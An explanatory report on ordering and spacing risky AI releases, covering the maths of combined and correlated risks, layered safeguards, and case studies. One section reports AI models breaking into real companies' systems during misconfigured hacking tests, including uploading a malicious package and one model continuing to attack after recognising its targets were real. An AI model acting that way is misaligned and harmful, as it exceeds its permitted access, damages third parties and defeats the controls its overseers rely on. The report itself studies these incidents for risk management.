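# How an AI developer should order and spread the risks of its releases

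## The decision and its basic arithmetic

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Once it has trained a model, the company has to decide who may use it and in what form. It can keep the model for its own staff, offer it to a short list of customers, open it to the public through an app or a programming interface, or publish the weights, the trained numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run and alter the model without the company's permission. A release here means any step that gives more people or systems access to a model, including publishing its weights and widening its use inside the company, known as internal deployment.

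Some releases carry a small chance of very great harm, and a developer is often preparing several of them at once. It has to decide whether to release each one, which goes first, which may overlap, and how long to wait between them. Under one set of assumptions, the schedule makes no difference to the danger, so any case for a particular schedule depends on at least one of those assumptions being false.

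### Three releases

Suppose a developer has these three releases ready.

| Release | What it is | Chance of irrecoverable catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A | A cyber-defence tool for vetted users, such as security teams at hospitals and banks | 0.5% |
| B | General access to a new model | 2% |
| C | Open weights | 3% |

The developer is invented and the percentages are illustrative. No real model lies behind them.

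The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two quantitative meanings of "risk": the probability of an unwanted event, and that probability multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be, often the number of deaths. The table uses the first meaning. Each percentage is an exposure, meaning the chance of harm that a release creates, given who has access, for how long, and with what safeguards. The same model therefore has a different exposure with a strict filter than with no filter. The percentages are also marginal risks, so they count only what a release adds to the risk that would exist without it. If a rival has already published equally capable weights, much of the danger people associate with C may exist anyway, and the 3% should exclude that part.

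An irrecoverable catastrophe is a harm after which no later decision can restore what was lost. Extinction is the plainest case, but Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines existential risks as those that threaten either the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its prospects, including a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Every other harm, however serious, is recoverable because it leaves society and the developer able to respond and learn. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that illustrates the difference. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. He thought the gap between the two wars was much larger than the gap between peace and the first war, because only the second war prevents all later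 human history.

Two recoverable harms are worse than one, so a developer can add up their expected harms. This doesn't work for irrecoverable catastrophes because, as *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) explains, once one of them has happened, it matters much less which of the others happen too. The developer should therefore care about the chance of getting through all of its releases without one.

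Comparing releases by probability alone also assumes that the possible catastrophes are about equally bad. *Total existential risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, defends this assumption for most cases, arguing that any such catastrophe is incalculably worse than a future in which humanity reaches its potential. It makes an exception for outcomes that also create vast suffering. The example leaves these outcomes aside.

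### How well anyone knows these numbers

No developer knows its risks to within half a percentage point. For Bostrom, the relevant probability is the confidence an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence available now. In this sense, an empty cave is unsafe if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it.

Bostrom also warns that when an analysis concludes that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that the analysis contains a hidden flaw may be much greater than the chance it assigns to the disaster. The following example, like every other calculation on the three releases, is this report's own. Suppose the developer's analysts put A's risk at 0.5%, but there is a 5% chance that they have made a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 10%. The figure to use is then 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.975%, which is almost double the analysts' estimate, and just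 over half of it comes from the possible mistake.

The philosopher Toby Ord gave a similar caution about the list of such estimates in his book *The Precipice* (2020). *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying that the numbers are there to show the right order of magnitude. The decimals in the example deserve no more trust than that. They make the arithmetic easy to check, but a real developer might struggle to tell even whether C's risk is nearer to 1% or to 10%.

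### One-off and ongoing risk

A risk estimate such as 2% is incomplete without the period it covers. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as one that comes from being in a particular state, so it accumulates over time. For example, without efforts at deflection, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, which Ord calls "transition risk", comes from moving into a new state, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. Plainer names for the two are ongoing risk and one-off risk.

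Releases rarely carry only one-off risk or only ongoing risk. General access to a model, release B, is mostly ongoing risk, since somebody could misuse the service on any day it runs and the developer can end most of the danger by switching it off. Publishing open weights, release C, is close to a one-off risk from the developer's point of view. Any misuse would also happen over years, but the developer takes on all of the risk when it decides to publish, because nobody can recall the copies.

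Ongoing risk is usually expressed as a hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time. If the hazard rate is a constant h per month, the chance of getting through T months without a catastrophe is e^(−hT). Suppose B's 2% risk covers 24 months of service. The hazard rate is then about 0.084% a month, and withdrawing the model after 12 months would cut the total risk from B to about 1%. The example therefore has to assume that each release runs for its own fixed period, whenever it begins, and that its percentage covers that whole period.

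The convention matters more than it seems to. If the developer planned to retire A and B on the same calendar date regardless of when each was released, releasing one earlier would lengthen its exposure, so the schedule would matter.

### The product rule

Two risks are independent if one occurring does not change the probability of the other. We assume for now that the three risks in the example are independent.

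A catastrophe from any one of the releases is enough to lose everything. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls this structure disjunctive, and notes that the total risk in such a model is never smaller than any of its parts. Here that means at least 3%. To find the exact figure it is easier to work with survival. The developer's releases end without catastrophe only if A does, and B does, and C does. For independent events the probability that all of them occur is the product of their separate probabilities. A release with risk p passes safely with probability 1 − p, so for any number n of releases:

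survival = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

In the example, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.995 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.945847, or about 94.58%, so the total risk is about 5.42%. A total risk limit, which caps the combined probability of catastrophe from all of a developer's releases over a stated period, would apply to this 5.42%.

Adding the three percentages gives 5.5%, which is slightly too high because it counts twice the cases in which two releases would each have been enough to cause a catastrophe. The largest overlap is between B and C, at 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06%. Correcting for all the overlaps gives 5.42%.

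For a handful of small risks, the simple sum is accurate enough, and it errs on the cautious side. Over a long run of releases, it becomes too inaccurate to use. Thirty independent releases like B carry a total risk of 45.5%, but the sum is 60%. With fifty, the sum reaches 100%, which would mean catastrophe was certain, but the true figure is 63.6%. Even so, a developer that accepts a 2% risk for one release and makes fifty such releases has accepted a risk of catastrophe well above 50%.

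People are bad at maximising products of probabilities. Elga and colleagues asked 783 Americans, recruited online, to imagine directing an organisation that works to prevent human extinction. Each had to divide $100 million among three independent risks to maximise the chance of surviving all three. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The best choice can be surprising. If the chances of surviving two dangers are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% gives a better chance of surviving both than raising the second to 80%, because 0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6% while 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%.

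When a developer's risks are only a few per cent, removing a percentage point is worth nearly the same wherever the developer does it. Cutting C from 3% to 2% raises overall survival to 95.56%, and cutting B from 2% to 1% raises it to 95.55%. The developer should therefore start with whichever point is easiest to remove. The experiment is more useful as a warning about intuition. Its participants were members of the public working on hypothetical problems, so it doesn't directly measure how a developer's safety staff would perform. But there is little reason to expect intuition to do well here, and the calculation is short enough to write down.

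### Why the order drops out

Neither the order nor the spacing of the three releases changes the total risk if three conditions hold. First, the risks are independent. Second, they are known and fixed, so each release carries the same risk regardless of when it happens or what else is available at the time. Third, the developer will make all three releases unless a catastrophe stops it from continuing.

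If the risks are independent and fixed, neither the order nor the timing of the three releases changes the chance that all of them pass safely. Each release passes safely with probability one minus its own risk, regardless of whether the earlier ones did, so the chance of getting through all three is the product of these probabilities. Changing the order of the releases changes only the order of the factors, which leaves the product the same. Making all three releases on the same day also gives this product, because the same three independent events must occur. The argument works for any number of releases, and for schedules that make some together and others apart.

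The order does change which release is likely to cause the catastrophe, if there is one. Each middle column in the table below gives the chance that any earlier releases pass safely and the release in that position then causes a catastrophe.

| Schedule | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 0.5% | 1.99% | 2.93% | 5.42% |
| C, then B, then A | 3% | 1.94% | 0.48% | 5.42% |
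| All on one day | 5.42% | – | – | 5.42% |

Leaving the most dangerous release, C, until last doesn't change the total risk. C's contribution falls from 3% to 2.93%, but only because there is a small chance that A or B has already caused a catastrophe by then, and the combined contribution of A and B rises by the same amount.

Unlike reordering the releases, dropping one lowers the total risk. Without C the total is 2.49%, less than half of what it was. So under these assumptions, a developer that responds to worries about open weights by promising to publish them last does not reduce the total risk, whereas promising never to publish them would reduce it substantially.

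Economics has a similar result. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask whether faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe more likely. In one part of their analysis, the danger comes from a series of "experiments" that each develop a new technology. If the risk of each experiment does not depend on how many others are running at the time, running them all sooner does not change the probability of catastrophe. They trace this assumption to a "Russian roulette" model by the economist Charles Jones, and they too observe that avoiding the advanced experiments altogether can lower the risk.

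Trammell and Aschenbrenner's version also covers cases where running things together changes the total risk. In their formula, the hazard rate (the danger per month) rises with the speed of development raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time spent on a given stretch of development, so the total risk of that stretch changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). When ζ is 1, that factor is 1 and speed has no effect, as in the example. Doubling the speed would add about 41% to the risk if ζ were 1.5 and remove about 29% if it were 0.5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not claim to know which case is the real one. Their model also describes the technology of a whole civilisation over a very long time, so a single company can apply the algebra to its releases but cannot get an estimate from the model.

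### Where the result fails

The proof is valid, so a developer who thinks order or spacing matters must believe that at least one of its assumptions is false. The assumptions can fail in six main ways.

1. A shared cause, such as one blind spot in the tests that all three releases passed, raises several risks at once and gives a reason for spacing if the fault can come to light in time for a repair, while an interaction is added risk that exists only because two releases are available at the same time.
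2. One release can change another's risk, as when defenders use A to mend vulnerable software before B reaches the public, a gain that depends on A going first.
3. A developer that can learn from B and cancel C on bad news is no longer committed to all three releases, and the same reasoning supports dividing one release into stages (periods of limited access), with a gate (a condition to meet) before access widens.
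4. Risk can change with time, and *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the two main effects of waiting, which allows work on making a system safer but prolongs exposure to the other dangers that the system might have helped to prevent.
5. People may enjoy benefits before a catastrophe, so two schedules with the same total risk can differ in value, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the best date depend partly on such gains to people already alive.
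6. Recoverable harms leave a developer and a society that can still act, so an early one may prompt better safeguards for the next release, and two at once may overwhelm the people who have to deal with them.

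## Checking whether the risks are really independent

The 5.42% total for releases A, B and C depends on the assumption that their risks are independent. That is a strong assumption about three products of one company, because the same people build them, the same outside firm may test them, and one mistake about what the models can do may affect all three estimates. A developer can check the assumption by comparing its releases two at a time.

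### Comparing releases in pairs

For each pair of releases, the developer writes down what the two share under six headings: weights, safeguards, the staff who monitor use, outside contractors, likely attackers, and untested assumptions. Ten releases make 45 pairs, so a developer with many releases may want to group similar ones first.

Suppose A is a specialised version of the model behind B, and C is a smaller model trained on much of the same data. The comparison might then look like this. The entries, like the percentages, are invented for illustration.

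| | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same model, tuned differently | Different models, overlapping training data | Different models, overlapping training data |
| Safeguards | Same misuse filter, looser for A | None, since anyone can remove C's | None, since anyone can remove C's |
| Monitoring staff | Same team | None, since nobody can monitor C | None, since nobody can monitor C |
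| Contractors | Same testing firm | Same testing firm | Same testing firm |
| Attackers | Criminals who want help with hacking | Criminals who want help with hacking | Groups that practise on C, then attack B |
| Untested assumptions | The tests found everything the model can do | The tests found everything both models can do | The tests found everything both models can do |

C shares no working safeguards or monitoring with the other two, but all three still share the testing firm and the assumption about its tests. Both are easy to overlook because neither is part of any product.

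*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) gives a similar list of "interlinkage channels" between competing AI developers. Besides shared models and training data, it includes cloud providers, test suites, the software that lets models act as agents, third-party tools, and staff who move between companies. Most of these can also connect two releases from the same company, so a developer could add any that are missing from its own list.

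### What kind of link it is

The right response to an entry in the table depends on what kind of link it describes.

If releases A and B use the same misuse filter, their risks share a cause. A trick that defeats the filter exposes both releases, and fixing the filter makes both safer.

B and C might interact. For example, a group might download C and use it to work out attacks in private, then use those attacks to get past B's filter and misuse the more capable model. C alone would not give the group that model, and if only B were released, the group would have to practise on the developer's own service, where the monitoring team might notice. Withdrawing B removes the added risk even if nobody repairs the filter. Two harms that society could survive separately can also interact, as when an epidemic arrives during a long power cut.

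Risks can also be linked by the developer's uncertainty about something the releases share. This link is harder to see, because nothing needs to connect the releases physically. Suppose the training data may have taught models B and C a dangerous skill that the tests failed to reveal. The two risks are linked until the developer knows whether the skill is there, because evidence of it in B would be a reason to expect it in C. After that, they are independent, since what B's users do doesn't affect what C's users do.

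To put numbers on this, suppose there is a 10% chance that the skill is present.

| | B's risk | C's risk | At least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill present (10% chance) | 11% | 21% | 29.69% |
| Skill absent (90% chance) | 1% | 1% | 1.99% |
| Developer does not know | 2% | 3% | 4.76% |

The bottom row is the weighted average of the other two, and it matches the developer's original estimates of 2% and 3%. Those estimates were correct given what the developer knew, but they did not show that about 62% of the pair's combined risk comes from the one case in ten where the skill is present. The obvious response is to test for the skill before making either release. If the test were perfect and the developer cancelled both releases whenever it found the skill, the combined risk of B and C would fall from 4.76% to 1.79%.

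One entry can describe more than one kind of link between risks. An entry for a testing firm, for example, could cover both a shared cause, such as an equipment fault that affects every product the firm tests, and shared ignorance, such as doubt about whether its tests are any good.

Insurers have a similar problem, which they call accumulation risk, where one event or a chain of connected events produces claims on many policies at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, sort the sources of this risk from AI agents into three classes. A single point of failure is a supplier that many customers depend on. Correlation here means an outside trigger that increases losses across otherwise separate deployments, such as a court ruling that expands liability. Systemic risk comes from many AI systems interacting. The first two are shared causes and the third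 is a kind of interaction. A developer that borrowed these classes would need to add shared ignorance, which is missing because it is a gap in the forecaster's knowledge rather than a way for losses to spread.

Trout and colleagues also give reasons why a fault at one model provider might do limited damage. Providers maintain several families of models with different weaknesses, most application developers keep a second provider in reserve, and frequent updates remove old faults quickly. These reasons are less reassuring for a developer considering its own releases. A reserve provider helps customers when their usual service fails, but it doesn't protect the public from an attacker who is using a model successfully. Updates also don't reach the copies of C that people have already downloaded.

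### Why correlation lowers the total

However the three risks are linked, the chance of at least one catastrophe is no lower than the largest single risk (3%) and no higher than the sum of all three (5.5%). The chance would be 3% if C would cause a catastrophe in every situation where A or B would, and 5.5% if no two of them would cause a catastrophe in the same situation.

The 5.42% figure, which assumes independence, is almost at the top of this range. If the developer has the individual risks right, wrongly assuming independence can make its total at most 0.08 percentage points too low, but as much as 2.42 points too high.

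Two risks are positively correlated if they tend to occur together. It may seem surprising that positive correlation lowers the total, but the reason is simple for two releases:

P(B or C) = P(B) + P(C) − P(both)

If B stays at 2% and C at 3%, the first two terms add up to 5%. Anything that makes the two catastrophes more likely to coincide increases the last term, which reduces the chance of at least one because the catastrophes are concentrated in fewer possible futures. In the hidden-skill example, the chance of both rises from 0.06%, the figure if the risks were independent, to 0.24%, and the chance of at least one falls from 4.94% to 4.76%.

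When small risks are independent, it matters little which one the developer reduces (Elga cites Appendix D of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* for this point). This may not hold when the risks are correlated. For example, if C would cause a catastrophe in every situation where B would, making B safer would not lower their combined risk.

A developer should not be reassured by the correlation result, because it holds the individual risks fixed, and discovering a link often changes them. A developer who had never considered the hidden skill would have put B and C at 1% each, for a combined risk of 1.99%. Realising that the skill might exist makes the two risks correlated, but it also raises the combined risk to 4.76%. The discovery is bad news even though the correlation makes the combined risk slightly lower than it would otherwise be.

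### Adding an interaction

The range of 3% to 5.5% covers only the risks included in the three percentages. The 3% for publishing C and the 2% for offering B each cover one release alone, so neither includes a danger that exists only when both are available.

If the interaction between B and C carries its own independent 1% risk, the product rule gives a 0.995 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.936389 chance of avoiding catastrophe, or a total risk of 6.36%. This exceeds the supposed maximum of 5.5%, which left out the interaction. Counting the interaction as a fourth risk raises the maximum to 6.5%.

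Elga suggests that people choosing between ways of reducing existential risk should compare complete packages, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk, instead of individual options. The same format suits releases, because an interaction between two releases shows up only in the total for a package that contains both.

| Package | Total risk |
|---|---|
| A and B | 2.49% |
| A and C | 3.49% |
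| B and C, available together | 5.89% |
| All three, with B and C available together | 6.36% |
| All three, with B withdrawn before C | 5.42% |

Adding C to A and B raises the total by 3.87 points, even though C's own risk is only 3%. Keeping B and C from overlapping lowers the total by 0.95 of a point, about twice as much as cancelling A would. The developer can't recall C's weights once they are published, so it can prevent the overlap only by withdrawing B before it publishes C. If it publishes C before it opens B, the two will overlap from the day B opens.

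Interactions also become more important as the number of releases grows. Ten releases have 45 pairs, and if each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of interacting catastrophically, the interactions alone would create a 4.4% chance of catastrophe. Most real pairs probably don't interact seriously, but a developer can't know which ones do without comparing them.

### Safeguards that fail together

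Correlation has the opposite effect on safeguards, because an attack gets through only if all of them fail, whereas one bad release is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose B has three layers of protection: training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, a filter that blocks harmful answers, and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. Each layer misses 10% of serious attempts at misuse. If the failures are independent, the share of attempts that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the layers always fail on the same attempts, the second and third layers add nothing and the share is 10%.

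Most real systems presumably fall somewhere in between, but even a small overlap makes an estimate that assumes independence far too low. Suppose 1% of attempts use a method that defeats all three layers, while each layer still misses 10% of attempts overall and the remaining failures are independent. Then 1.07% of attempts get through, more than ten times the 0.1% expected if all failures were independent. Adding a fourth layer that the same method defeats would barely help, because at least 1% would still get through.

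Whether safeguard layers fail together affects each release's risk before anyone combines the risks. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a capable group makes one attempt to cause a catastrophe with B, and that the attempt will succeed if it gets past the safeguards. If the layers always fail together, B's risk is 20% × 10% = 2%, the figure in the example. If they fail independently, it is 20% × 0.1% = 0.02%. A developer that wrongly assumed independence would underestimate B's risk by a factor of a hundred, and adjusting later for correlation between B and the other releases would not correct the mistake.

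### One testing firm and four developers

In 2026, four competing developers discovered they had been exposed to the same fault. Irregular is a security company that tests AI models for hacking ability before release. In many of its tests, a model has to break into a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. Between 30 July and 18 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during Irregular's tests.

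Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the prompts told models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and another company, the machines were online, and models that came across real systems treated them as part of the exercise. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in total.

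OpenAI (2026) reported a similar incident on 4 August, after a warning from Irregular on 29 July. Meta reported one the next day. According to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. According to Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026), Irregular said the other developers had run into the same issue.

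Anthropic's July incidents share this cause. Anthropic's September follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth incident, from January, and attributed all four to misconfigured tests built by the same partner. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* names that partner as Irregular.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* makes the stronger claim that the issue came from a single test scenario, in which the fictional target's name happened to match a real web domain, and that the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the three July incidents came from three different scenarios and only one involved a matching name. In another, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and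 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that one of Google's three incidents also involved a matching name, but that in the other two the model used credentials it had found in public repositories.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made the same objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." The distinction affects what a developer should fix. Cutting off the internet would have prevented all of the break-ins, including those that could have been prevented by checking that fictional names don't match real domains. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all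 internet access for the models it tests.

Not every break-in that summer can be blamed on Irregular. OpenAI's models reached the AI platform Hugging Face through a previously unknown vulnerability, and the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access in the tests where it found unsanctioned behaviour. But counting every incident as an independent failure would exaggerate how many separate things went wrong.

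Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that one misconfigured test environment is a supplier-management problem, whereas four labs separately losing control of four models would be stronger evidence of what the models can do. That is a fair reading of the common cause, but it doesn't settle how the models should have behaved. Two Anthropic models recognised that their targets were real, and the newer one stopped while the older one kept attacking.

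In these incidents, one untested assumption also weakened several protections at once. Everyone wrongly believed that the test environment was sealed. The models ran without the usual misuse safeguards because the tests were meant to measure their full ability, which Anthropic says is safe only if the environment is properly sealed. The same false belief was written into the prompts, so the models had less reason to suspect that their targets were real.

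A developer that spaces out its releases hoping to discover shared faults has to look for them during the gaps. In this case, the earliest known incident happened in January, but nobody noticed the problem until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Even that search missed the January incident. After Anthropic found the open connection, it told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI only two days later. Trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment before each run might have been enough to find the fault.

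These harms were recoverable, and they can't be used to estimate the chance of an irrecoverable one. They do show that competing companies can share a fault through a common contractor, even when they wouldn't expect to. Three releases from one developer, all tested by the same firm, would be at least as exposed to a shared fault.

### Whether anyone can measure the links

Links between risks are much easier to list than to quantify. Trout and colleagues propose several measures of accumulation risk, including the share of AI agents that rely on the same three model providers, the same cloud companies, or the same tools and data sources. They also want a map of how agents interact. They say nobody tracks these things systematically, although rough figures exist for some. By their account, three model providers supply more than 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies provide roughly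 60% of the computing services that AI agents run on.

Even with perfect data, these measures would show how far a fault could spread but not how likely one is. A single developer would also learn little from them about its own releases, because those all come from the same provider.

Mehta borrows from bank regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made banks hold larger reserves of capital against riskier assets, and sought extra reserves when credit was growing quickly across the whole sector. Mehta proposes comparable "buffers" for models that AI companies use internally. The buffers would consist of extra testing, independent audits, restricted network access and slower expansion, and they would grow when AI capabilities were advancing quickly across the industry. Three measures would determine their size:

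- *Effective Compute-at-Risk* multiplies the computing power used in training by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how many systems and people it can affect.
- *Cumulative Red-Team Hours* counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with fuller access.
- *Alignment Robustness Score* measures, from 0 to 1, how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

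A developer could calculate all three, but the results would depend heavily on judgement. In Mehta's worked example, a hypothetical model has a compute-at-risk of 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the 5 × 10²⁵ threshold for the strictest controls. Using the highest plausible scores for autonomy and reach raises it to 6.4 × 10²⁵. Raising the reach score alone is enough to cross the threshold, at 5.25 × 10²⁵, while raising the autonomy score alone gives only 3.8 × 10²⁵. Whether the strictest controls apply therefore depends on how many people and systems the model might affect if it went wrong, which is very difficult to know in advance.

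The testing measure is just as sensitive. Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the hypothetical model, but only 588 count after weighting, short of the required 1,000. Most of the reduction comes from giving the company's own testers an independence weight of 0.3. With a weight of 0.65, the same work would meet the requirement. The paper reports no experiments, and Mehta describes the thresholds as illustrative and acknowledges that the measurements needed to compare links between companies do not yet exist.

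A more basic problem for the independence check is that each measure describes one model at a time. Two models would get the same scores whether their weaknesses were identical or completely different, so the scores can't show whether those weaknesses are correlated.

Mehta's proposal for detecting links between companies is more useful here. A central coordinator would raise an alert if, for example, the same type of jailbreak (a method of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) worked at two or more companies within a set period. A developer can run that test on its own products. If its testers find 50 ways past A's filter, they can try all 50 on B. If 30 work, the two releases share many of their weaknesses, and the developer should fix those 30 before trying to calculate a precise correlation. Testers can compare the layers protecting a single release in the same way.

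Such tests measure small, frequent failures, and nobody can be sure that catastrophic ones would follow the same pattern. No statistics exist on irrecoverable catastrophes from AI releases, let alone on how often two would coincide. But Trout and colleagues report that by the 1970s nuclear insurers were rating the risk of accidents with remarkable accuracy despite having very little data, which they credit partly to extensive site inspections and specialist engineering staff. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to inspect the filters, contractors and test environments that its releases share.

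Until it has done that work, a developer can use upper limits that hold however the risks are correlated. For the three releases with the interaction, the limit is the sum of all four risks, 6.5%. For B's three safeguards, the limit is 10% of attempts getting through, which assumes that the safeguards fail together, as if B had only one layer. A developer should count the other two safeguards only after showing that they catch attacks the first one misses.

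## Choosing which release comes first

The order of A, B and C makes no difference under the assumptions behind the 5.42% total, so any reason to prefer one order must come from something those assumptions leave out. One release may make the others safer, or bring benefits worth having early. The developer can withdraw only some releases, and it will learn more from some than from others. Each of these differences supports a rule about which release should go first, but each rule holds only under a certain condition.

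### Releases that make later ones safer

Suppose hospitals, banks and software companies use A, the cyber-defence tool, to fix weaknesses that criminals could otherwise exploit with the help of B or C. Suppose also, for illustration, that these fixes cut B's risk from 2% to 1.2% and C's from 3% to 2%, but only for a release that comes after A. A's own risk stays at 0.5%.

| Order | B's risk | C's risk | Total risk |
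|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (or A, C, B) | 1.2% | 2% | 3.66% |
| B, A, C | 2% | 2% | 4.44% |
| C, A, B | 1.2% | 3% | 4.64% |
| C, B, A (or B, C, A) | 2% | 3% | 5.42% |

Releasing A first instead of last cuts the total risk by about a third. Releasing only B and C would carry a risk of 4.94%. Adding A lowers that risk by 1.28 percentage points if A goes first and raises it by 0.48 points if A goes last.

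Releasing A first helps only if the repairs are made before B and C arrive. If the developer is going to release A anyway, any reduction in risk is enough reason to put it first. Releasing A purely for safety requires a larger reduction, because it must offset A's own 0.5% risk. In the example, this means achieving about 27% of the hoped-for reductions. With less than that, releasing B and C alone would be safer.

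This rule is a small-scale version of differential technological development. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) recommends that whole societies follow this principle by slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. *Superintelligence*, also by Bostrom, applies the idea to the order in which technologies arrive. If a well-designed superintelligence could protect people from dangerous nanotechnology, building it first means facing mainly its own risks, whereas building nanotechnology first means facing the risks of both. The table has the same structure, with A as the protective release. But Bostrom is mostly concerned with technologies that somebody will probably develop eventually, while a single developer can also decide never to make a release.

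### Giving defenders a head start

The clearest real example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use to break into a system or disrupt it), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a leaked draft from the company warned of a coming wave of models whose ability to exploit flaws would far outpace defenders.

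Anthropic gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic said it did not plan to make this model generally available, but hoped to release models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. In the example's terms, it released A and held back B.

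Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

Repairs to open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, came much more slowly. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Anthropic also said that many reports were still within the usual 90-day period before public disclosure, and that its count probably missed some patches.

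Later figures allow for some of that delay. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, copies the company's May totals. The dashboard itself gives the totals for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). The last two rows below are calculated from the others.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
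| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled in just over five months, but the number without one almost tripled. Patching flaws had become harder than finding them. The November figures may overstate how well users are protected, because some users never install published patches. But 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without outside review, so some of the unpatched flaws may not be real.

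Critics have cited lower figures. VulnCheck (2026), a security company, calculated that five months into the project only 202 of the 26,153 flaws Anthropic claimed to have found had been fixed, or 0.8%. This is lower than Anthropic's 12.4% mostly because VulnCheck divided by every possible flaw the models had flagged, including those nobody had yet checked or reported. Dividing Anthropic's November patches by all 37,966 of its findings at that date gives 1.7%.

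Neither figure measures how much safer anyone became. Both leave out repairs that partners made to their own products, and fixing one flaw in a library that billions of devices use may matter more than fixing hundreds in obscure programs. Still, the figures suggest that releasing A first could reduce risk much less than hoped. A very crude estimate would assume that A reduces the later risks in proportion to the share of reported flaws patched. With 12.4% patched, the order A, B, C would carry a total risk of 5.20%. That is lower than if A were released last, but higher than the 4.94% from not releasing A at all.

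A developer that relies on this rule should therefore base the timing of B's release on the repairs installed, not on how many weeks defenders have had the tool. It should also pay for the repairs. Anthropic's usage credits were worth up to 25 times as much as its donations to open-source groups, although the credits could pay for writing patches as well as finding flaws. By June the company said it intended to shift its support steadily from finding flaws towards fixing them.

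### Whether early access helps the wrong people

Early access for defenders may help attackers too. A vetted user could misuse the tool or let somebody steal access to it. A published patch shows attackers where to look in systems that haven't installed it, and a list of unpatched flaws would help anyone who stole it. Anthropic accepts part of this objection, saying that new risks arise while models find flaws quickly and people patch them slowly. It withholds the details of most flaws until there is a fix, publishing only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that can later prove what the company knew and when.

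The main reply is that attackers will get similar tools anyway. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. If so, holding A back would keep the capability from attackers only briefly, and defenders would lose their head start.

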